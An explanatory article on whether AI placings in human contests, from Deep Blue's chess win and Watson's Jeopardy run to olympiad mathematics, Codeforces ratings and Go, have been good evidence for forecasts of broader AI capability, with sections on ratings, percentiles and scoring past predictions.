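# AI placings in human contests as forecasting evidence: the track record

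## Placings, percentiles and the claims drawn from them

Researchers have tested AI systems in contests meant for people since the 1950s, first at board games and later at video games, programming and mathematics. A good result usually prompts claims about what it means for AI in general, and the accuracy of those claims has varied widely. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but little general AI followed. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for school students, and within about a year AI systems had solved open problems in research mathematics.

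A *placing* is the rank, medal level or percentile that an AI system's result would earn among human contestants. A *signal claim* is a statement that a contest result shows capability outside the contest, or will soon be followed by it. A *dismissal* is a statement that the result is poor evidence of such capability. *Transfer* is success at tasks outside the contest, by the same system or by systems built with the same methods, and it determines whether the signal claim or the dismissal was right.

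### How a machine gets a rank, a medal or a rating

A rank depends on who else competed, and so does a medal, though less visibly. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sit two papers of three problems each, with four and a half hours per paper and seven points per problem, for a maximum of 42. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) limit medals to half the contestants, unless two thirds of the jury vote for more, and set a target ratio of about 1:2:3 for gold, silver and bronze. Gold therefore goes to roughly the top twelfth.

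The jury sets the medal thresholds only after the contest, so they vary considerably from year to year. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* lists the gold cut-off as 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A score of 28 would have earned gold in 2021, bronze in 2022 and silver in 2024. Ties also make medal numbers change in jumps. A twelfth of the 630 contestants in 2025 is about 52 people, but 72 won gold. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that since 2015 jury members have voted using charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the scores behind them, which makes self-interested voting harder.

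No machine can enter, since contestants must be under about 20 and still at school. For a machine, "gold" means that people gave it the six problems and marked its answers, and its total reached the threshold set by that year's contestants' scores. Whether its score is comparable with a contestant's depends on the *contest conditions*, meaning the limits on time, computing, attempts, tools and human help. Human contestants can use pens, rulers and compasses, but not books or calculators.

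A *rating* is a number that predicts results. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the usual scale for chess, where a player's expected score against an opponent is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A win counts as one and a draw as half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, and 400 gives 10/11 (about 0.91). Players gain points when they score more than expected and lose points when they score less. A rating is meaningful only relative to others in the same pool of players. In April 2018, for example, the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 from the world federation and 2473 from the American one.

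Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates its problems as well as its users. A problem is rated 2000 if a user rated 2000 has an even chance of solving it at first sight. If the Elo formula holds, a user rated 1600 has about one chance in eleven of solving it.

Giving a rating to a language model that never entered takes some reconstruction. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, took problems from past Codeforces contests, had a program submit each model's solutions to the site's own judge, and worked out what rank *m* the model's points would have earned among the *n* people who had really competed. They then solved for the rating *r* that fits that rank:

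m = sum over all n humans of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i) / 400))

Each term is the chance that person *i*, whose rating is *r_i*, finishes ahead of a contestant rated *r*. The sum falls as *r* rises, so a computer can solve for *r* numerically. OpenAI's o1-mini was rated 1578, near the 90th percentile of Codeforces users.

The rating of 1578 depends partly on how the test was set up. Quan and colleagues allowed eight attempts per problem, with the usual penalty for failed ones. They assumed that every model would answer within the first minute, so the models lost no points for time, unlike people with the same rating. They left out the hardest division because most models could not solve even its easiest problems, and they found that easier divisions often yielded higher ratings.

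### Percentiles and the people behind them

A percentile is the percentage of a *reference group*, the people used for comparison, who scored lower. The choice of group can matter more than the score. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a result around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept the reported score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the reference group.

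| Reference group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | not estimated |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

The February figure is inflated because most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop from the top tenth to slightly below the middle is far too large for that assumption to explain. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score and raised doubts about how the essays had been marked.

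Contest fields are even more unusual samples. Someone at the bottom of the IMO table has usually come through several rounds of national selection. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go further and take everyone alive as the reference group. Their scale has a base of ten, so a hundredth of the world's population could do a task at level 2, and a thousandth could do one at level 3. Nobody has tested the world's population, so they use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples. Either proposal would give "human-level" a definite meaning, but an olympiad medal would still not be a measure of general ability.

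### Why a placing means more in a person

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman argued in 1904 that a general factor underlies performance on different tests. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reports that scores on such tests predict academic success, job performance and even longevity.

Olympiad scores also predict later success well, at least within mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people whose last IMO fell between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate and 2.6% more publications, and points on the hardest problems were the strongest predictors. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as doctoral graduates of top-ten departments to win a Fields Medal,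 the best-known prize in mathematics. Scores predicted these outcomes even though, as Agarwal and Gaule point out, olympiad contestants have hours to solve problems with known solutions, alone and without a library, while research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses.

Success in other contests predicts less than success at the IMO. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) found that one IMO gold medallist in 56 went on to win a major science prize, but it found only one prize for anyone from the chemistry olympiad and none for the biology olympiad. Chess skill is only weakly correlated with cognitive ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.24. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 among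 unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Excellent chess is therefore weak evidence of excellent general reasoning, even in a human champion.

A contest placing can indicate a person's wider abilities because contestants have so much in common. They share a kind of body and brain, years of schooling and a time limit. A teenager who solves an IMO problem can also read a letter, follow an argument and notice when a question makes no sense, so nobody needs to test for these abilities. Interpreting professional exam results also depends on a shared background. Candidates for a medical board have been through medical school, and Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that a language model's pass does not imply the same expertise. Even among humans, later achievement also depends on surroundings. Agarwal and Gaule found that participants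 from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than participants from rich countries with equal IMO scores.

Psychologists have a formal condition for carrying a test from one population to another, called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models. Let *X* be the test answers, *ξ* the trait that the test is supposed to measure, and *g* a group. The test is invariant if

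F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level *y* and every group, where *F* is the distribution of answers. In words, two test-takers with the same amount of the trait should produce the same pattern of answers, whichever group they belong to. If a machine can reach a high score by a route that needs little of the trait, the condition fails and the score loses its human meaning.

Scores on different tests cannot correlate for a *specialised system*, which is built or trained for one contest. A chess computer, for example, cannot sit a second test. A *general-purpose model*, a language model meant for many tasks and entered with little or no contest-specific building, is harder to judge because its abilities do seem to correlate. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. An earlier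 study, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found an average of 0.56. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% usual in people.

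This is evidence against the view that a language model's placing has no bearing on anything else, but it is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, models differ enormously in size and training, and bigger models do better at most things. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters, and Sühr and colleagues suspect that the factor may reflect little more than the amount of computing used in training. Second, the correlations only compare models with one another. They suggest that a model which beats its rivals at mathematics will also beat them at law, but not that a model which matches a gold medallist at mathematics will match the medallist's other abilities. Even the relative pattern has exceptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number predicts most benchmark scores well, but also that some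 models are strong in one domain and weak in another.

### Three kinds of signal claim

People who say a contest result "means something" may be predicting any of three things, each of which needs different evidence to test it.

The most modest prediction is that the system, or its successors, will keep improving at the contest. This prediction is only about the contest, but wider claims often depend on it. Later editions test it within about three years. A higher placing under equal or stricter contest conditions confirms it, and a plateau refutes it. The later problems must be new to avoid *contamination*, the presence of a contest's problems or solutions in a model's training data. The IMO helps by asking for unused problems every year.

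A bolder prediction is that the methods will work in a named field, such as drug design or research mathematics. It is confirmed if people in that field use the same system, or one built the same way, to get results they would have valued from a colleague. Five years is a reasonable time to wait, since adoption is slow. The prediction has failed if the field advances by unrelated methods instead.

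The boldest claim is that general or transformative AI is nearer. As usually worded, this can hardly be wrong, since any future event gets nearer every day. It becomes testable if the author names a date or a list of abilities. If the author names neither, the test is whether systems descended from the contest winner can do a broad range of unrelated work within ten years, which is a generous allowance. General AI that arrives thirty years later through a different method does not confirm the claim.

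### What a result is worth as evidence

A claim can come true even though the result that prompted it was poor evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, keeps the two apart. In its odds form:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

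In an invented example, a system missed olympiad gold by one point last year, and its developer has since given it ten times the computing power. The hypothesis is that its methods will produce new research mathematics within five years; the alternative is that they will only ever work on contest problems. An observer puts the hypothesis at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Gold this year is 90% likely either way, because the system is good at contest problems in both cases. The system wins gold. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so anyone who accepts these numbers should leave the odds at 1 to 4.

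Suppose instead that the system proves an open conjecture, which the observer had given a 30% chance under the hypothesis and a 3% chance under the alternative. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 71%.

A surprising result does not always help decide between two hypotheses. If gold had been only 10% likely under both, it would have been a surprise, but the ratio would still have been 1. (It might still have been strong evidence on a separate question, such as how fast contest scores are rising.) Most arguments about a placing are about the ratio's denominator, which is the probability of the result if the methods are narrow. Sühr and colleagues apply a similar standard to psychological tests given to language models. Borrowing from the psychologist Paul Meehl, they ask for experiments that put a theory in "grave danger", because a result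 that was likely even if the theory were false does little to support it.

### Scoring old claims fairly

The scorer first records the claim's author, date and exact wording. Before looking at what happened, they decide which of the three predictions the claim makes and when it falls due, using the author's own deadline if there is one and otherwise a window of three, five or ten years. The scorer then marks the claim as borne out, failed, still open or impossible to score. Dismissals are scored in reverse, so one fails if transfer occurs within the window. The windows are conventions, and anyone who prefers others can rescore a claim from its date and wording. How much the contest result should have changed people's views is a separate judgement that requires the likelihood ratio.

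This procedure fails most often because of vague wording. Phrases such as "a milestone", "a step towards intelligence" and "just brute force" cannot be scored because they are compatible with any future, even when the speaker's meaning seems obvious. A missing date is a smaller problem because the scorer can use a default time window, but the choice of window may decide a close call.

Hindsight is harder to guard against. A reader who knows the outcome will see foresight or folly in sentences that are ambiguous, which is why it helps to decide what a claim means before checking the outcome. Hindsight also distorts the likelihood ratio, since a result that everyone now takes for granted may have been far from certain when the claim was made.

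People repeat the predictions that turned out very wrong or remarkably right, and forget the hundreds of sensible remarks in between. A collection of famous quotations can show that a mistake was possible and who made it, but we cannot use the share that came true to estimate how well people read contest results. Forecasting platforms and recorded bets are better for this because they fix the question in advance and keep the dull answers as well as the memorable ones.

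## Chess, from the 1950s to Deep Blue and after

### The early forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon presented the prediction in a talk to operations researchers, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. The talk included three more ten-year predictions: a computer would prove an important new theorem, one would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

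Simon and Newell's evidence was a handful of programs. One, written with Clifford Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a rudimentary level. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few, but added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed old AI forecasts, read the remark as optimism about highly general AI within a few decades.

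Simon still defended the predictions in 1998, when the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask him for a reference. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). But the deadline, the riskiest part of the chess forecast, passed thirty years before a machine beat the champion in a match. The reasons were also only half right, because Simon and Newell expected progress from heuristics, rules of thumb like those people use, whereas the winning machine relied mainly on speed.

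In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon went further, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, credits the sentence to a 1973 article, but it was already in the 1958 paper. Ensmenger also points out that the three wanted a program that found good moves by simulating human thought. A defender could therefore say that Deep Blue was not the machine they had in mind, but the claim would then mean little more than that a machine that thinks like a person has captured something about how people think.

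The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote more cautiously in 1950 that a solution to chess would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Many people narrowed their idea of thinking after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, also tied chess to general intelligence, but he predicted that a pure chess program would never beat everyone. In a passage of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that he labelled speculation, he wrote that any program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game to discuss poetry instead. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that Deep Blue's first match was enough to disprove this, even though Kasparov won. The machine could already beat almost anyone, but it could not answer whether a bishop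 on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won the first match by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov's loss in the rematch removed that support. Davis had allowed for such a loss, arguing that a reasoner capable of abstraction would remain far more adaptable whatever happened at chess. That view is reasonable, but it differs from Hofstadter's claim about chess programs.

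Kasparov made a similar mistake in 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors. He said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he thought impossible.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | 1967 | Failed on date; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
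| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Failed on date; a computer at Argonne National Laboratory proved a new theorem in 1996 |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958: a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect | None given; ten years from the win is 2007 | Failed |
| Hofstadter, 1979: only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone | None needed | Failed in 1997 |
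| Kasparov, 1989: a machine that beats the champion can also write the best plays | None needed | Failed in 1997 |

### How chess became AI's standard test

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended using expensive computer time on chess by calling the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is simple and convenient. The comparison became common. Ensmenger argues that the rules of chess cannot explain its success as a test, since checkers and Go have clear rules too. Chess also had prestige, and many early programmers played it. A standard notation made centuries of games usable as data, tournaments supplied opponents, and ratings measured progress. Language researchers had no comparable measure, which put them at a disadvantage when funding fell in the 1970s.

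Shannon had described two ways to write a chess program. A "Type A" program examines every line of play to a fixed depth. A "Type B" program uses chess knowledge to pick out a few promising lines, as people do. Shannon preferred Type B, and so did most early programmers, whose computers were too slow for anything else. In the 1960s, a Type B program from MIT played a Type A program from Moscow by telegraph, and the Moscow program won after nine months. In the 1970s, the program Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship by searching widely, and programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

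The great practical advantage of Type A programs was that a faster computer made them stronger without any new ideas, so their programmers could report progress every year. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for a program that beat the world champion, which rewarded only winning. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in 1997 that the field had behaved like geneticists who raced their fruit flies: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

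Ensmenger concludes that chess distracted researchers from more productive work. His evidence is strong for computer chess itself, where the focus on tournament results led researchers to stop trying to model human thought. It is weaker for AI as a whole, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved without chess, and others made progress on speech and vision in the same decades without using methods from chess.

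People also cited chess results in arguments that those results could not settle. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play a newer program, MacHack, which beat him. They publicised the result widely, though Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player and his criticisms of AI did not depend on how well he played.

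The history of a test changes how much a forecaster can learn from its result. In 1958 it was reasonable to think that a machine without general reasoning had little chance of beating the chess champion, so a win would have been strong evidence of general reasoning, with a high likelihood ratio. By the 1990s, decades of steady improvement had shown that search and faster hardware might be enough. A win was then almost as probable with narrow methods as with general ones, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

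### How Deep Blue chose its moves

A chess player has about 38 legal moves on an average turn, and a typical master game lasts about 84 turns, counting both sides. The number of possible games of that length has more than 130 digits. No computer can examine them all, so a program looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

The machine then works backwards using a procedure called minimax. Suppose it has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to positions worth +3 and −2 to the machine. After the second, they lead to positions worth +1 and 0. The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for the machine, so the first move is worth −2 and the second is worth 0, and the machine plays the second.

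A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work. If the machine has already found that the second move guarantees 0, it can reject the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −2, without examining the other replies. Looking three moves ahead for each side means about 38⁶, or 3 billion, final positions. Perfect pruning cuts this to about 2 × 38³, or 110,000. Pruning works best when the program examines strong moves first, so Deep Blue's chips generated captures before other moves.

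Deep Blue began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a champion program of about 1980, ran a thousand times faster. Belle examined 160,000 positions a second. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors and examined about 200 million positions a second, about 1,250 times as many. It typically looked six to eight moves ahead for each side.

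Deep Blue's speed was of little use unless it also evaluated positions well. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes an evaluation function with about 8,000 features, most of which the IBM team programmed by hand with advice from grandmasters. For example, a rook gained value from standing on an open file, but less at the edge of the board, less if an enemy pawn blocked it, and less still if another piece guarded that pawn. The team adjusted the features' weights whenever practice games exposed a problem. Design slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processors, set out a plan to include every evaluation term found in chess books and add terms for every known weakness of computers.

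The team also gave the machine an opening book of 4,000 positions, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and others had chosen to suit the machine's strengths and the openings Kasparov was likely to play. A separate database gave perfect play for endings with five or fewer pieces, but no such ending arose in the 1997 match.

Human chess players need judgement and memory because they can search so little, but Deep Blue could replace much of that judgement with search. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud over positions from real games. The best players examined no more possibilities than players just below them, but they examined better ones. Neil Charness later followed a weak amateur for nine years as he became one of Canada's leading masters. By the end, the player searched no more extensively than before, but he knew far more about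 positions and strategy.

This substitution is possible because both chess players can see everything, the rules give an exact list of legal moves, and a program can work out the result of any move without trying it in the real world. McCarthy, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, pointed out that chess programs depend on the limited branching of the game. Simon and Newell had distinguished structured problems like this from unstructured ones in their 1957 talk. One of their examples of an unstructured problem was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. The executive has no list of legal moves and no agreed way to score the result, so minimax cannot be applied.

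### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at normal tournament speed, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. Before the rematch, IBM's team improved the evaluation function and the endgame databases and hired more grandmasters.

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, in New York in May 1997. In the second he offered a pawn, expecting the computer to take it, as computers usually did. Deep Blue declined it and kept up its own attack, and Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn. He suspected that a person had intervened, though nobody has found real evidence of it. IBM refused to show him the machine's records until the match was over. The next three games were draws. In the sixth he made an early mistake in an opening he had not played since 1982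 and resigned after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3.5 to 2.5.

Six games are too few to show which player was stronger. By the Elo formula, a score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points, but chance could easily produce a lead of that size. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. The result does show that the machine could compete with the best player in the world, which was enough to support the wider claims about Deep Blue.

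### What people said in May 1997

*Newsweek* had billed the match as "The Brain's Last Stand". The columnist Charles Krauthammer, writing in the *Weekly Standard*, called the result "the lightning flash that shows us the terrors to come" and compared the machine to an ape that had just straightened its back and spoken its first words. The engineer Daniel Hillis, by contrast, expected intelligent and even conscious machines to arrive gradually, and thought people would get used to them.

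IBM's position was less consistent. At the time, its public statements denied that Deep Blue used AI, on the grounds that it did not imitate human thought. The computer scientist Richard Korf objected that by this standard AI would keep its failures and lose all its successes. AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), the papers of a workshop held that year, opens with one called "Does Deep Blue use AI?". IBM's later history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, instead presents the match as a sign that computers that could simulate human thinking were coming. It also says the same kind of computing promised to help discover drugs, assess financial risk and find patterns in large databases.

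Others saw no wider meaning in the match. Dreyfus said on television the next day that it had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent like people. Ten years later he told Hoekenga that treating it as progress was like treating an ape's climb up a tree as progress towards the moon. The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator. The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter thought consciousness might depend on the physical materials of the brain, and said the gap between people and their imitations "will never be closed".

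His colleague Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, accepted that the machine was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about what it had done. But he rejected the usual reason for dismissing the result, which was that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He wrote that any real explanation of intelligence must eventually break it down into unintelligent steps, like the operations of a single neuron.

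McDermott also asked how people could be so sure of what grandmasters do. A grandmaster might be comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, but the right one simply comes to mind, which looks like insight. A computer doing the same thing would show every laborious comparison, and critics would call it blind. He called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, and said that denying it thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same image in 1996 to argue the opposite, that chess did not require deep thought after all, just as flying did not require flapping.

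McDermott's argument about mechanism has held up well. The language models of the 2020s also consist of simple arithmetic operations, yet they can write programs and prove theorems. The argument shows only that brute force does not rule out intelligence. It gives no reason to expect a chess machine's methods to work elsewhere, and McDermott did not say that they would.

His record as a forecaster was mixed. In 1996 he told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, and he was proved wrong within about fifteen months. In 1997 he saw no big breakthroughs on the horizon and called neural networks one useful technique among several. That forecast held up fairly well for ten years but not for twenty. He also thought it possible that computers would seem alive before they seemed intelligent, because cheap computing power would give them sensors, wheels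 and grippers. Instead, fluent conversation with computers became common before capable robots did.

After ten years, Krauthammer's warning had not come true and Dreyfus's dismissal had proved correct, though part of Dreyfus's reasoning was wrong. He believed the best route to an intelligent machine was to give it a body, but the general-purpose models that later succeeded at many tasks had none. Gelernter's "never" is still unresolved and has no deadline by which it could be proved wrong.

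David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, may have made the most accurate prediction in an essay for IBM's website just before the match. He suggested that a win for Deep Blue would end the period in which fast hardware alone could solve interesting AI problems, and that the next problems would need pattern recognition. Systems that learned patterns from data did produce the main advances of the 2010s, although they also needed vast amounts of computing.

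### The next fifteen years

The 1997 machine never played another match. IBM dismantled it, and parts went to the Smithsonian. The company founded a Deep Computing Institute in 1999 and built a new line of parallel supercomputers called Blue Gene. IBM also credits Deep Blue with wide influence on financial modelling, data mining and drug development, but names no specific drug or financial result that depended on it.

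The credit is hard to assign because Deep Blue combined parallel computing, which was useful in many fields, with chess chips, an evaluation function and an opening book that had no use outside chess. IBM was already selling the supercomputer on which Deep Blue ran. Stork told Hoekenga that such machines suit problems that divide into nearly separate parts, such as the airflow over different sections of an aircraft. A claim that supercomputers would help chemists was therefore sound, but the match added little evidence for it.

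The narrower prediction, that computers would keep improving at chess, came true quickly. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 without special chess chips. Players began to train with programs routinely. Veselin Topalov prepared for the 2010 world championship on a Blue Gene computer, and IBM links the rise of strong players in India to the spread of computer training.

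Progress towards general AI owed little to this work on chess, and AI researchers mostly stopped treating the game as a guide to the mind. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter summing up that attitude: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Searching a tree of moves remained useful, however, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero combined it with a neural network that had learned chess by playing itself.

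### Watson, from quiz show to hospital

IBM's next famous contest involved language, which made the case for transfer look much better. In February 2011, its Watson system played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, helped in part by its speed on the buzzer. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one in many ways, and buzzed when its confidence was high enough.

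The day after the final broadcast, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced a plan to bring Watson into medicine and said they expected the first products within 18 to 24 months. This was an unusually clear signal claim, with a named field and a date. IBM announced medical products with other partners in early 2013, so the forecast was roughly right about products, but it was wrong if taken as a forecast of useful medicine.

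The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent more than $62 million on a Watson project that never reached routine use with patients. A University of Texas audit criticised how the centre had managed the project but did not assess the technology. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations by Watson for Oncology, a related product. STAT also reported that the product's training relied on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

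Some published results looked better. At a hospital in Bangalore, Watson's recommendations for 638 breast cancer cases agreed with those of a panel of specialists 93% of the time. But agreement with doctors does not show that patients did better, and a hospital that already has such a panel gains little from a machine that gives the same advice.

IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the main health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The business now operates as Merative.

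Watson worked with language, which brought it closer to medicine than Deep Blue had been, but the quiz tested few of the abilities that Watson's medical products needed. A quiz question has one accepted answer, usually written down somewhere, and a contestant who is unsure can stay silent. A doctor has to recommend something even when a cancer patient's records are incomplete or the evidence conflicts.

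### General-purpose models at the chessboard

Some general-purpose language models have had broad abilities but played chess poorly, unlike Deep Blue, which excelled at chess and could do nothing else. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science contests, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models. The models received the position as text and could not use a chess engine. A model that proposed an illegal move could try again up to three times before losing the game. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four games against OpenAI's o3 because it could not keep finding legal moves.

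The o3 model won the tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human player, commented on the games and informally guessed, from a few of them, that o3 was rated about 1200 and Grok about 800. Hoekenga gives 1200 as roughly the median for American tournament players, and 2851 as Kasparov's peak. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 would score about one point in 13,000 games against Kasparov at his peak. Yet o3 was among the strongest models of its time at mathematics and programming, and a human expert in those fields would normally find the rules of chess easy to follow.

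*LLM CHESS* (2025), by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, tested more than 50 models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Many of the models could not reliably finish a game or win. Much of the difficulty was in keeping track of 64 squares through a long exchange of text, and one illegal move could undo a series of good ones.

The weakness comes from how the models are trained, not from the basic design of language models. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played at a rating of around 1750 when testers gave it games in standard notation, while later and more capable chat models played worse. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network of the same general type on millions of games that a chess engine had annotated, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games without searching ahead. A model's poor chess is therefore weak evidence about what it can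 do in fields where its developers have trained it heavily.

In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess leaderboard, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation that had entered the 2025 tournament. The leaderboard rates models by their games against one another, so its ratings are not comparable to human chess ratings. The gain over one generation was large enough that Carlsen's estimates should be applied only to the models of mid-2025.

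## Go and competitive video games

### Forecasts that Go would hold out

People who thought Deep Blue's win proved little often named Go as a better test. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.6 billion positions, roughly a thousand times as many as in chess. Positions are also harder to judge than in chess, because one stone can decide whether a large group survives, so counting stones doesn't reliably show who is ahead.

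The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". The article also said that a win at Go would show AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search worthless for the game and said a program would have to play like an intelligent person. In 2002, ChessBase's *Forget chess* disagreed and expected number-crunching to succeed first, as it had in chess.

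Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, gave the most detailed forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted a champion-level Go machine within ten years, using Deep Blue's brute-force method. He reasoned that newer pruning techniques would shrink Go's search tree to a manageable size, that a program could store its conclusions about each local fight and reuse them, and that faster chips would supply the remaining speed. He guessed that searching a trillion positions a second would be enough; the program that won in 2016 examined about 60,000 a second.

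By 2014 the best Go programs could beat a professional if they started with four extra stones. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of them, guessed that winning without the extra stones would take "maybe ten years". Silver and Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected at least another decade.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years, or longer | 2097 | Failed; a program won in 2016 |
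| ChessBase, 2002: brute force will probably succeed first | None | Failed; the winner relied on learned judgement |
| Hsu, 2007: champion level within ten years, by brute force | 2017 | Right on date, wrong on method |
| Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years | 2024 | Failed; eight years too late |
| Unnamed experts, before 2016: at least ten more years | About 2026 | Failed within months |

Most of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, but they are only a handful of remembered quotations, and the experts' forecast in the last row comes from the winning team's own announcement. Hut also hedged his forecast with "may".

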